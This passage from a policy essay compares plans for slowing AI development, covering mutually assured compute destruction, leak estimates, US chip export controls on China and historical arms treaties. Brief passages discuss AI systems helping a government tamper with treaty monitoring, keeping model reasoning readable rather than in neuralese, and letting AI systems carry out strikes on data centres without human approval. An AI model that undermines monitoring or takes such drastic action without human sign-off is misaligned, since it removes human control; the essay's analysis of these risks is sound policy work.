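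We have little evidence for choosing between these figures. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports Ho and Whitfill's view that the whole debate about software-driven explosions rests on weaker data than most people realise. Nobody has seen AI systems do research with 10,000 times today's compute. The calculation also leaves out the stock of banned methods, which would make the explosion faster than the table shows.

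Forethought's objection holds without the 600-fold figure. Even at 2.5-fold, an explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two months in 2033, and governments would find it much harder to respond in time. The exact speed matters more for the remedy the AI Futures Project proposes.

### Destroying the data centres

If the deal failed, the United States and China would destroy each other's data centres, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the rival country. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this reversibility as one of the plan's four principles.

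The locations are deliberately hard to defend. American forces could not hold a site in Mongolia against China, so if the deal broke down they would have every reason to wreck the machines as they left, and China would not need to bomb them. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips elsewhere to fall back on, in proportion to what it owned before the deal.

Forethought doubts that a government would detect a violation soon enough. A country planning to cheat could first tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps with help from millions of AI systems as good as human experts. It could also copy its model and its new methods to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed, and so start the next race with a lead. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

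Even a prompt warning might not help if destruction took days. The country that cheated could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips or flown in troops to defend the sites. Forethought proposes keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. But stopping a cheater gets harder with a third power. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could stop Europe alone, and each would have to trust its main rival to do its part.

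The time available depends on how fast the explosion would be. At the fivefold figure, a government that took four days to detect and respond to a violation would have eleven days to spare in 2033 but would be more than three days too late in 2040. At the 2.5-fold figure, it would still have five days to spare in 2040. So the threat becomes less reliable as the stock grows, unless detection also gets faster.

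Forethought worries most that a government would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country expects retaliation if it strikes first, so both sides hold back. This deal works only if a country is willing to strike when the other cheats. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own and that its economy would suffer at once. It could avoid both losses by joining the race instead.

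The reserves make this choice harder for China. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. China would have 8% of the reserves and the United States 80%, so China would go from a little over half of America's compute to a tenth of it. The threat is weaker against the United States because it would lose most of its chips but gain a much larger lead over China.

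Destroying the data centres might not be enough. By the late 2030s, robots and automated factories could quickly build new ones, so each country would have to destroy most of the other's industry as well. Forethought notes that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get American export controls on its chips removed, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying much of the economy. It suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but would also give machines the power to start something close to a war, possibly with ruinous results if they acted on a false alarm.

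### Freezing chips and advancing through software

Forethought leans towards the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new chip factories and any growth in compute, but let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement failed, nobody would have an enormous stock of new chips to use.

It admits that this has serious drawbacks. Developers could not use extra compute to keep reasoning readable, so they would have to move to neuralese sooner, with help from weaker AI systems. Forethought replies that somebody will eventually have to learn to align systems that use neuralese, because anyone who broke a permanent ban could use a method that was already known.

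New methods would also leak to secret projects. Companies could make them less useful there by choosing scale-dependent methods, which do little for a project with few chips. They could also design their software around their own hardware, so that it ran badly on anyone else's. But a company can't be sure in advance that a new method will be scale-dependent.

A freeze on chips might not keep software progress slow once AI systems can do the research. Somebody would then have to enforce a limit on the pace of research, which is the same difficult task that regulators face under Plan A.

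Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer. Its main reason for starting with software is that governments could reverse that choice. If researchers found they could not trust models that reason in neuralese, governments could allow more chips and go back to readable reasoning. A government that started with hardware and then found it could not detect cheating would have to demolish data centres and factories worth trillions of dollars, against the wishes of everyone who used them. Governments will also learn more about monitoring and secret projects, so it helps to keep both choices open.

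The argument is persuasive about chips, but it wrongly assumes that software is easy to hold in reserve. A government can destroy a data centre, though that would be unpopular, but it cannot make thousands of researchers forget a method. Letting software advance first therefore gives up an option too, and the loss is permanent if the method works on a few hundred chips. Adding compute later would also take years, because companies would need new factories and the engineers might have found other work during a long freeze.

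### Comparing the two orders

The choice between open and secret research affects leaks as much as the choice between chips and software does. One of Plan A's authors combines the estimates for algorithms with guesses about how often model parameters would be stolen: 10% under open research, 1% with edited reports and 0.1% under strict secrecy. Gains from compute leak only through the parameters. The author assumes that progress is split evenly between algorithms and compute, so each of the first two rows below is the average of the two rates. For open research, the average of 67% and 10% is about 38%.

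| Research rules | Half from algorithms, half from compute | All from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything published | 38% leaks | 67% leaks |
| Guarded site, edited reports | 24% leaks | 47% leaks |
| Researchers cannot leave or communicate | 7% leaks | 14% leaks |

Under any one set of rules, relying on software nearly doubles the leak. A software-based plan with strict secrecy, however, would leak 14%, compared with the 38% that Plan A accepts for the sake of openness, but it would lose the outside scrutiny that Plan A values most. A leaked method would also be less useful during a hardware freeze, because secret projects would have fewer chips to run it on and could not easily replace those that failed.

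Openness is particularly dangerous if somebody discovers a method that needs little compute. Under Plan A, the whole world could read about it at once and find plenty of chips to run it on. One commenter therefore wanted governments to classify research on learning algorithms, as they do research on nuclear weapons. Another replied that if American and Chinese officials both knew the method, either government could use it in secret, and the deal would depend on both being too afraid to try.

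Plan A has the stronger case for safety while the deal lasts, because its developers can keep AI reasoning readable and use strong AI assistants without depending on methods that nobody understands. A hardware freeze is safer if the deal ends badly. Which matters more depends mostly on how likely a breakdown is and whether the threat to destroy chips would work. With a 50% chance of a breakdown in ten years, a plan that is safe only while it lasts is a poor choice. One Plan A author seems to accept this, writing in the AI Futures Project discussion that growth in compute is preferable within a reversible deal backed by the destruction of chips. If governments can't make that threat believable, this argument gives little support for a 10,000-fold increase in chips.

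The politics don't clearly favour either plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that shared algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but could make Plan A unacceptable in Washington. Forethought shares part of this worry. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would have all the same algorithms as the United States, a stronger industrial base, and more than half as many chips, up from a tenth before the deal. A hardware freeze would preserve America's lead in chips, so Beijing would have less reason to sign.

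A contributor to the scenario has proposed Plan A*, which would keep much of Plan A but restrict the supply of chips instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress. The shortage of compute would cause most of the slowdown, and the contributor thinks the plan could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another participant in the discussion called it one of about five plans that could compete with the original.

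## Chip export controls as a test of restricting hardware alone

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, but it has not limited what Chinese researchers may study or how large a model they may train. These export controls are therefore the closest thing to a real trial of restricting hardware while leaving research free.

Chip export controls are very different from a hardware halt. They are aimed mainly at China, so Nvidia sells the chips it can't sell there to other buyers, and the world's stock of compute keeps growing. Their purpose is also different, because a halt is meant to limit how capable AI becomes anywhere, while export controls succeed if China falls further behind, however fast AI advances. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces them to a 2022 declaration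 by Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, that America needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

The rules have also changed direction several times. The Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then within months approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, also in return for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

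| Date | Change in the rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and for advanced chip-making machines | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 more companies listed | Chinese buyers had already stocked up on memory |
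| May 2025 | Government stops enforcing a new worldwide licensing system | Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have been able to buy advanced chips |
| January 2026 | H200 sales to China considered case by case | No sales by late February |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Asian data centres look for American customers |

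### Redesigned chips and early purchases

The 2022 rule relied heavily on a chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia limited the A800 and H800 to exchanging data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600, but left most of their processing power intact. Chinese companies could legally buy them for about a year. In 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the data speed test with limits based on total processing power and processing power per unit of chip area.

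Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, was an H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them. The chip became more useful to Chinese developers as reasoning models spread.

Chinese companies also had time to buy before rules took effect. The Congressional Research Service explains that companies can learn what is coming while officials write new controls, and that temporary licences sometimes allow sales to continue once the controls are in place. Under conditions that China's competition regulator set in 2020, Nvidia must also let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics chips.

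Buyers also stocked up on memory before it was restricted. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed next to a processor, and without it the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of it. The United States banned sales of the more advanced types to China in December 2024, but press reports that August had already named Huawei and Baidu among the companies buying extra supplies from Samsung.

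A stockpile of chips runs out quickly in an industry that grows this fast. If a company's need for new chips rises 2.5-fold a year, in line with worldwide sales, a year's supply at today's rate covers only about five months of next year's needs. Buying early therefore delays a rule's effect by only months, though the stockpiled chips keep working.

### Renting abroad and producing at home

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power in another country and sending its data there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip sales to most of the world and restricted this kind of access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This left an opening, according to Quartz (2026), and Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may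 have obtained Nvidia's newest chips through foreign subsidiaries without the required licences. A year later the Commerce Department reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever its subsidiary is.

The November 2026 rule directly covers the renting of computing power. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The limit, which treats linked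 data centres as one, is equivalent to about 750 H100s, which would need twelve years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, doubling the time between releases corresponds to losing about three quarters of the company's compute. Moonshot's expectation is a forecast, reported second-hand, but it suggests that the earlier controls left a leading Chinese laboratory with access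 to a great deal of computing power overseas.

Other customers will use the chips that Chinese companies give up. The Business Times also reported that data centres in Asia were already sounding out American clients. The rule may therefore slow Moonshot while giving its American competitors slightly more compute.

China's domestic production has grown, but it has not filled the gap. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold China at 14 nanometres or above. According to CSIS, SMIC used older machines and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia within China, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia worldwide in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The limits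 on memory and chipmaking machines appear to be working better than the limits on finished chips.

Lifting a hardware restriction didn't get chips to China quickly either. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the new H200 policy would let China buy just under a million of them, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. Those purchases would have increased China's computing stock, roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by about half. But Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported no sales two months after Trump's decision. The American conditions held up shipments, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips before, raising security concerns about the H20 as soon as Washington allowed its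 sale.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories efficient

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which many people took as proof that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's technical report says that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 did better on most tests than the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta had released five months earlier and trained for about 31 million chip-hours on H100s.

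Nearly all of that elevenfold difference comes from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which is older than the controls. Google researchers had published very large models of this type by 2021. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, while Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so the smaller number of active parameters cuts the arithmetic about elevenfold. Meta's choice of a less efficient design explains more of the difference than any chip shortage in China.

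Other parts of DeepSeek's work do look like a response to the controls. Its engineers limited each piece of text to experts on at most four machines, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. Both measures helped with the H800's slow links. An American company with H100s had less need for these measures, so they mostly recovered performance that the export version had lost.

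Other AI developers were also becoming more efficient. Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that DeepSeek-V3's training cost was roughly in line with the normal downward trend. Amodei runs a competitor and supports the controls, so he isn't neutral. But his assumption that costs fall fourfold a year is well within the range of other estimates.

The evidence from 2026 is also ambiguous. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, released GLM-5.4 in November, four days after the remote-access rule took effect. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion. The design must have been in development well before the rule, though Chinese companies were already short of chips. Z.ai hasn't given up on larger models, since it is also building one with about three trillion parameters, which it had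 planned to release that month.

DeepSeek may not have been so short of good chips, either. According to Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled*, a US congressman questioned an export enforcement official in February 2026 about a report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, probably in breach of the controls. The official replied that smuggling was happening. If the report is right, that model is weak evidence of what researchers can do without such hardware.

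Chinese developers also save compute through distillation from stronger American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that the spread of this practice could undercut the chip controls. The delay to Z.ai's larger model suggests how much distillation matters, since one of the people who spoke to The Business Times blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against it at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that depends on a competitor's answers is using the competitor's chips indirectly rather than replacing the missing chips with better methods.

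To show that scarcity caused the gains, researchers would need to find that methods improved faster in China than in laboratories with plenty of chips. That comparison is hard because American laboratories were also short of chips in 2026. Mixture of experts, distillation and the general trend of improving methods can account for most of the known savings.

### The gap in capability and the gap in compute

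China's best models are much closer to America's than its compute would suggest. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, China would need about two years and five months to reach America's present level.

The gap in capability is a matter of months, though its size depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model, which anyone can download. At release, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and its Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. The gap grows every day until the next release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December 2026. These figures exclude American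 companies' unreleased models.

Other measures show a larger gap. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead and had about seven times China's compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on tests of hacking ability. In a British and American study reported by Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on such tests, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

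This is partly because the nine-to-one ratio compares the compute of whole countries, while individual companies develop the models. America's compute is divided among more large developers and other uses. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

A simple calculation shows what lag to expect from compute alone. Suppose two companies have equally good methods, but one has R times as much compute. If compute multiplies by G each year and the efficiency of methods by M, the smaller company is behind by

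ln R / (ln G + ln M) years

With G at 2.5, the results are as follows.

| Compute advantage, R | Lag if methods improve 3-fold a year | Lag if methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 7.5 months | 4.7 months |
| 9 | 13 months | 8 months |

The company-level ratio gives an expected lag of about five to seven and a half months, close to most of the measured gaps. Chinese laboratories could therefore be this near the frontier without being more efficient than American ones. Only Raschka's gap of two to three months is clearly shorter, and distillation or preparation for the benchmarks might explain that.

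How far behind a developer is depends on more than its access to chips. Amazon faces no export controls and is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026, further behind than any of the Chinese models above.

The controls may still give the United States the advantage it wanted. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that the United States could therefore deploy about nine times as many AI workers, even with equally good models. That advantage would be a success for a policy about relative power, but it would not stop anyone from developing a dangerous capability.

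### From one country to the whole world

The Chinese case suggests that a hardware halt alone could take a long time to limit AI capabilities. Four years of export controls have not stopped Chinese developers from reaching each new level of capability within months of the leaders, using a small fraction of the world's chips. A halt would leave the leading companies with far more hardware than that. If research stayed unrestricted, they could probably go well beyond today's models before the fixed stock of chips held them back.

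A worldwide halt to chip production would close several of the loopholes, because companies can't rent, smuggle or stockpile chips that nobody has made. But if the halt exempted chips for games or phones, officials would again have to define which chips qualified, and manufacturers would again design chips to fit the definition. Companies could also still stock up before the halt began.

Research would probably advance more slowly under a worldwide halt in chip production than it has in China under export controls. Chinese laboratories could read about methods that others had tested on growing numbers of chips, and could train on the answers of stronger models. Their own chip supply also kept growing, though more slowly than it would have without controls. Under a worldwide halt, the leaders would have no better-equipped country to learn from and would have to find every new method on the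 chips they already had. However, many of the researchers looking for methods suited to a fixed stock of chips would have far more compute than DeepSeek did.

The remote-access rule may provide better evidence in 2027. If Moonshot loses its foreign compute and slows to half speed while American companies keep their pace, its lag should grow by about six months a year. If the lag stays near three months, compute matters less to a follower than Moonshot expects. But American companies are also tightening their safeguards against distillation, so a growing lag would not show how much of the slowdown came from lost compute.

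## What partial restrictions did to earlier technologies

The export controls on chips are four years old, but governments have restricted parts of other technologies for much longer. Those cases may help show whether restricting one part of AI would shift effort to the unrestricted parts, and whether progress would jump once the restriction ended.

### The search for earlier overhangs

In December 2023 AI Impacts published Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a survey of past technologies that found no examples. To count as an example, a technology had to stop improving for an outside reason, such as a law or a war, while one of its main inputs kept getting better. Progress then had to speed up because of the better input and return to its old trend. Heninger examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological records and a database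 with 135 entries on costs and production. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

The closest match was the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because the Second World War turned industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very quickly for two years, but it stalled again without quite reaching its old trend.

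Other candidates failed for different reasons. Optical cables and particle accelerators both improved in bursts after slow periods, but unsolved technical problems caused the slow periods. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became much more productive. Heninger found no usable figures for the cost of making drinks, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, so prices probably did not collapse when it ended. He also pointed out that people who want lighter regulation of nuclear power hope to cut construction costs about tenfold, whereas a return to the industry's 1960s cost trend would mean a millionfold cut.

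Heninger concluded that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause, if the pause ended at all. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974. A ban also drives away investors and researchers, who may be slow to return.

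This finding is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. Most of the technologies graphed never had a pause imposed from outside, so their graphs could not have shown an overhang even if pauses cause them. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* made a similar point, arguing that overhang is likely after a pause but that pauses are extremely rare. There are only a handful of real pauses to examine, and one partial match among them is weak evidence either way.

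A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be a special case. Most technologies are held back by the need for research into the technology itself, but AI may be held back mainly by a shortage of compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this, since it is the one case where a different industry kept improving the main input. But fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, while AI is one of the largest markets for the chips it uses, so chips would probably improve less during a pause in AI than jet engines did during the pause in record-breaking.

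### Shifting and slowing

A restriction shifts effort when people move money and talent to unrestricted work. It slows progress when total effort ends up lower than it would otherwise have been. The same restriction can do both, and critics who find a shift often assume too quickly that nothing slowed down. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Of the cases below, only the stem cell policy has a careful estimate.

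| Restriction | Limited | Left free | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers | Number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Still in force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads on each missile | Expired in 1977, but both countries kept to it |
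| US stem cell policy, 2001 | Federal money for work on new embryonic cell lines | Private, state and foreign work | Reversed in 2009 |
| Nuclear safeguards, since the 1950s | Use of civilian nuclear material for bombs | Much knowledge of bomb design | Still in force |

These five cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. People remember the naval treaty and SALT I partly because their loopholes became famous, so the list probably exaggerates how often restrictions shift effort to what is still allowed. Four of the five concern weapons, and military rivals have an unusually strong reason to use whatever remains legal. The list also leaves out bans without obvious gaps, which can fail too. For example, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret.

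### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battle fleets. At a conference in Washington, they agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), according to Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*. They also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years and to limit aircraft carriers. They set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, but a cruiser could displace no more than 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than eight inches.

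Navies soon built cruisers up to those limits. Before a second conference in 1927, Time reported that the rule had produced a new type of fast cruiser costing about $10 million, and counted 25 of them across the five treaty powers, 14 of them British. Japan meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for the battleships it could not have, according to the historian Sadao Asada, quoted in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022). The United States was slower. In November 1928 it had not finished any large cruisers, but it was building eight and the Senate was considering 15 more, according to figures in Hansard (1928), the record of British parliamentary debates.

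The five powers were also adding smaller ships. They laid down 41 cruisers, 197 destroyers and 107 submarines between November 1918 and April 1925, according to Hansard (1925). But that count starts more than three years before the treaty, so it can't show how many of the ships were built because of the treaty.

A rough comparison of tonnage suggests that only part of the shipbuilding effort moved from capital ships to large cruisers. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives the capital ships forgone as 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, or about 1.8 million in total. By the end of the 1920s the three countries had built or planned about 51 large cruisers: 23 American, 16 British and 12 Japanese. At 10,000 tons each, these total 510,000 tons, less than a third of what the treaty removed. The comparison leaves out smaller ships, and some of the scrapped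 battleships were old and would soon have been retired anyway. Still, if the treaty had only shifted shipbuilding from one class to another, the cruiser programmes should have been far larger. Britain's cruiser fleet shrank from 112 ships in 1914 to 51 in 1928, because it retired old cruisers faster than it added new ones.

Finance ministers also slashed defence budgets in the five years after the treaty, the historian Roger Dingman writes in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute. He says historians now generally agree that the treaty reduced spending without ending the competition between navies.

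Historians disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Costlow argues that it mostly ratified cuts that governments had already chosen. Since 1919 Britain had planned its budgets on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years, and Japan's navy minister privately admitted that his country had "no chance" of completing its planned fleet. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, describe a less certain situation. American admirals insisted on finishing their building programme, Britain's government had resigned itself to at least eight new capital ships, and most people at the conference expected a deal that would let all three fleets grow. Both accounts could be partly right, since each government wanted to save money but was unlikely to stop building while the others continued.

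Closing the loophole took eight years. The 1927 conference failed because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers, but a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited them. The United States agreed to complete no more than 15 of its planned 23 large cruisers before 1936, Japan stayed at 12 and Britain gave up three, according to a report from that April in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. The treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* also extends the break in battleship building through 1936. That supports Heninger's view that governments tend to prolong temporary bans.

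Japan walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936, and the naval treaties lapsed at the end of the year. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The treaty maximum had been 35,000. Its designers had started work in 1934, while the limit still applied. This looks much like an overhang, since the design was waiting when the limit ended. Some of the increase only restored what the treaty had stopped, because Britain and Japan had both planned ships of about 48,000 tons in 1921. The increase also came slowly, as the *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941.

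The American build-up was much larger. A commenter in the forum discussion of Heninger's survey calculated that the US fleet grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Aircraft had improved enormously while the navy was building few ships, so the new carriers were far more useful than those of the 1920s. Heninger found a dataset in which the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, seemed to show overhang, though no other great power's did. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him that the figures were too unreliable to use. A bigger problem is that the United States was at war for most of those five years and would have built a huge fleet even if there had never been a treaty.

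The limits also changed what navies invented. The treaty barred the United States from fortifying its bases in the western Pacific, so American admirals worked on carriers, long-range submarines and ways to fight far from port. In Dingman's account this left them better prepared for the Pacific war than the Japanese, who spent heavily on giant battleships. If a rule on AI moved researchers towards methods it did not cover, some of those methods might likewise prove more powerful than the ones it restricted.

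### Nuclear tests before and after 1963

The Partial Test Ban followed a less formal halt. From November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did no nuclear tests, though their laboratories kept designing weapons. The Soviet Union then resumed testing with little warning, and the United States followed within weeks.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
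|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

Both countries more than doubled their testing in the year the halt began, much as companies might rush to buy chips or start training runs before a deadline. After the halt, they tested faster than ever before. Even with the halt, they carried out 244 tests in the four years from 1959 to 1962, compared with 210 in the previous four.

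This is the clearest case of catch-up in this section, though Heninger's survey does not discuss it. It resembles a cap on AI training that leaves research unrestricted, because the laboratories could prepare new designs but not test them. However, the number of tests is a poor measure of how much the weapons improved. The Soviet Union also had political reasons for a show of force, since it resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

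The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in a 1963 treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground testing remained legal, and President Kennedy won over his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous underground programme. The United States carried out about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with about 24 a year from 1951 to 1958. Roughly two thirds of all American tests took place after the treaty, and the Soviet share was similar.

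Testing therefore moved almost entirely underground. The treaty may have slowed the development of the largest bombs, because the biggest American underground test had a yield of just under five megatons, a third of the biggest in the atmosphere. But by then the armed forces wanted smaller warheads, which they could test underground. The treaty did little to limit weapons development, but it was very effective at reducing radioactive fallout, because all three countries stopped atmospheric testing for good. France and China, which had not signed, continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

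A partial restriction that moves a dangerous activity somewhere safer succeeds if the location was what made the activity dangerous. A training cap that moved AI companies from larger models to more experiments would succeed only if the danger came from larger models and the experiments did not lead to equally dangerous systems.

### Missiles and the warheads they carry

Some of the warheads tested underground went onto a new kind of missile that could send several warheads to separate targets. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, did not ban these missiles. In a five-year agreement signed in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines. They chose launchers largely because satellites could count them but could not see how many warheads each missile carried.

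By the late 1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon submarine missiles that usually carried ten. Together, these 1,046 missiles could attack about 6,600 separate targets, more than six times as many as with one warhead each. The Soviet Union first tested missiles of this kind in 1973 and deployed them soon afterwards. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what such missiles would mean.

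The agreement was not responsible for all those warheads. The United States had flight-tested both missiles in 1968 and begun deploying them before the signing. The freeze probably did slow the Soviet Union, which had been adding launchers quickly. But it mostly neither shifted nor slowed the American buildup, because it limited launchers, which the United States had no plans to add, and left out warheads, which it was already adding.

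Goldstein and Maurer describe SALT I and its successor as agreements that let both superpowers deploy many new weapons. According to the foreword to their book, the political scientist Hedley Bull had seen this danger in the naval treaties, whose limits on big-gun ships encouraged work on carriers and submarines. Bull warned that limiting only intercontinental weapons could have a similar result.

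SALT I expired in October 1977 without a sudden arms buildup, because both governments announced they would keep to its limits while negotiating a replacement. The replacement, SALT II, limited the number of missiles with several warheads and the number of warheads on each. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries broadly observed it until 1986. By then, each had thousands more warheads than in 1972, when SALT I was signed.

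A cap on the size of single training runs has the same weakness as a limit on the number of launchers. The number of operations in one run is fairly easy to define and check, but capability per operation is growing fast and is much harder for an inspector to see.

### Stem cells and alternative money

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, and many foreign governments were more permissive. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* described how scientists working on new lines had to raise funds and set up separate laboratories with new staff and equipment. The extra work put some researchers off. Fred Gage, who studied how stem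 cells become brain cells, said he was limiting his effort in the field.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) provides the best estimate of the policy's effect. It compares every paper that cited one of 16 important early works on human embryonic stem cells with papers that cited one of 51 early works on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields began growing rapidly in the United States in 1998, but no policy restricted research on RNA interference. If American stem cell research declined relative to foreign research while American research on RNA interference did not, the policy was the likely cause.

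In 2002 and 2003, American output was about 59% below the predicted level. From 2004 to 2007 it was only 29% below, and by 2007 the gap was too small to detect.

Leading American universities and scientists with foreign partners led the recovery. Output fell by about a third on average at the 25 leading universities and by 46% elsewhere. The leading universities, which could raise their own money, recovered almost completely. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors two years later. American scientists with foreign partners also did better than those without. State funding explains little of the rebound, because hardly any had reached researchers when output began to rise again.

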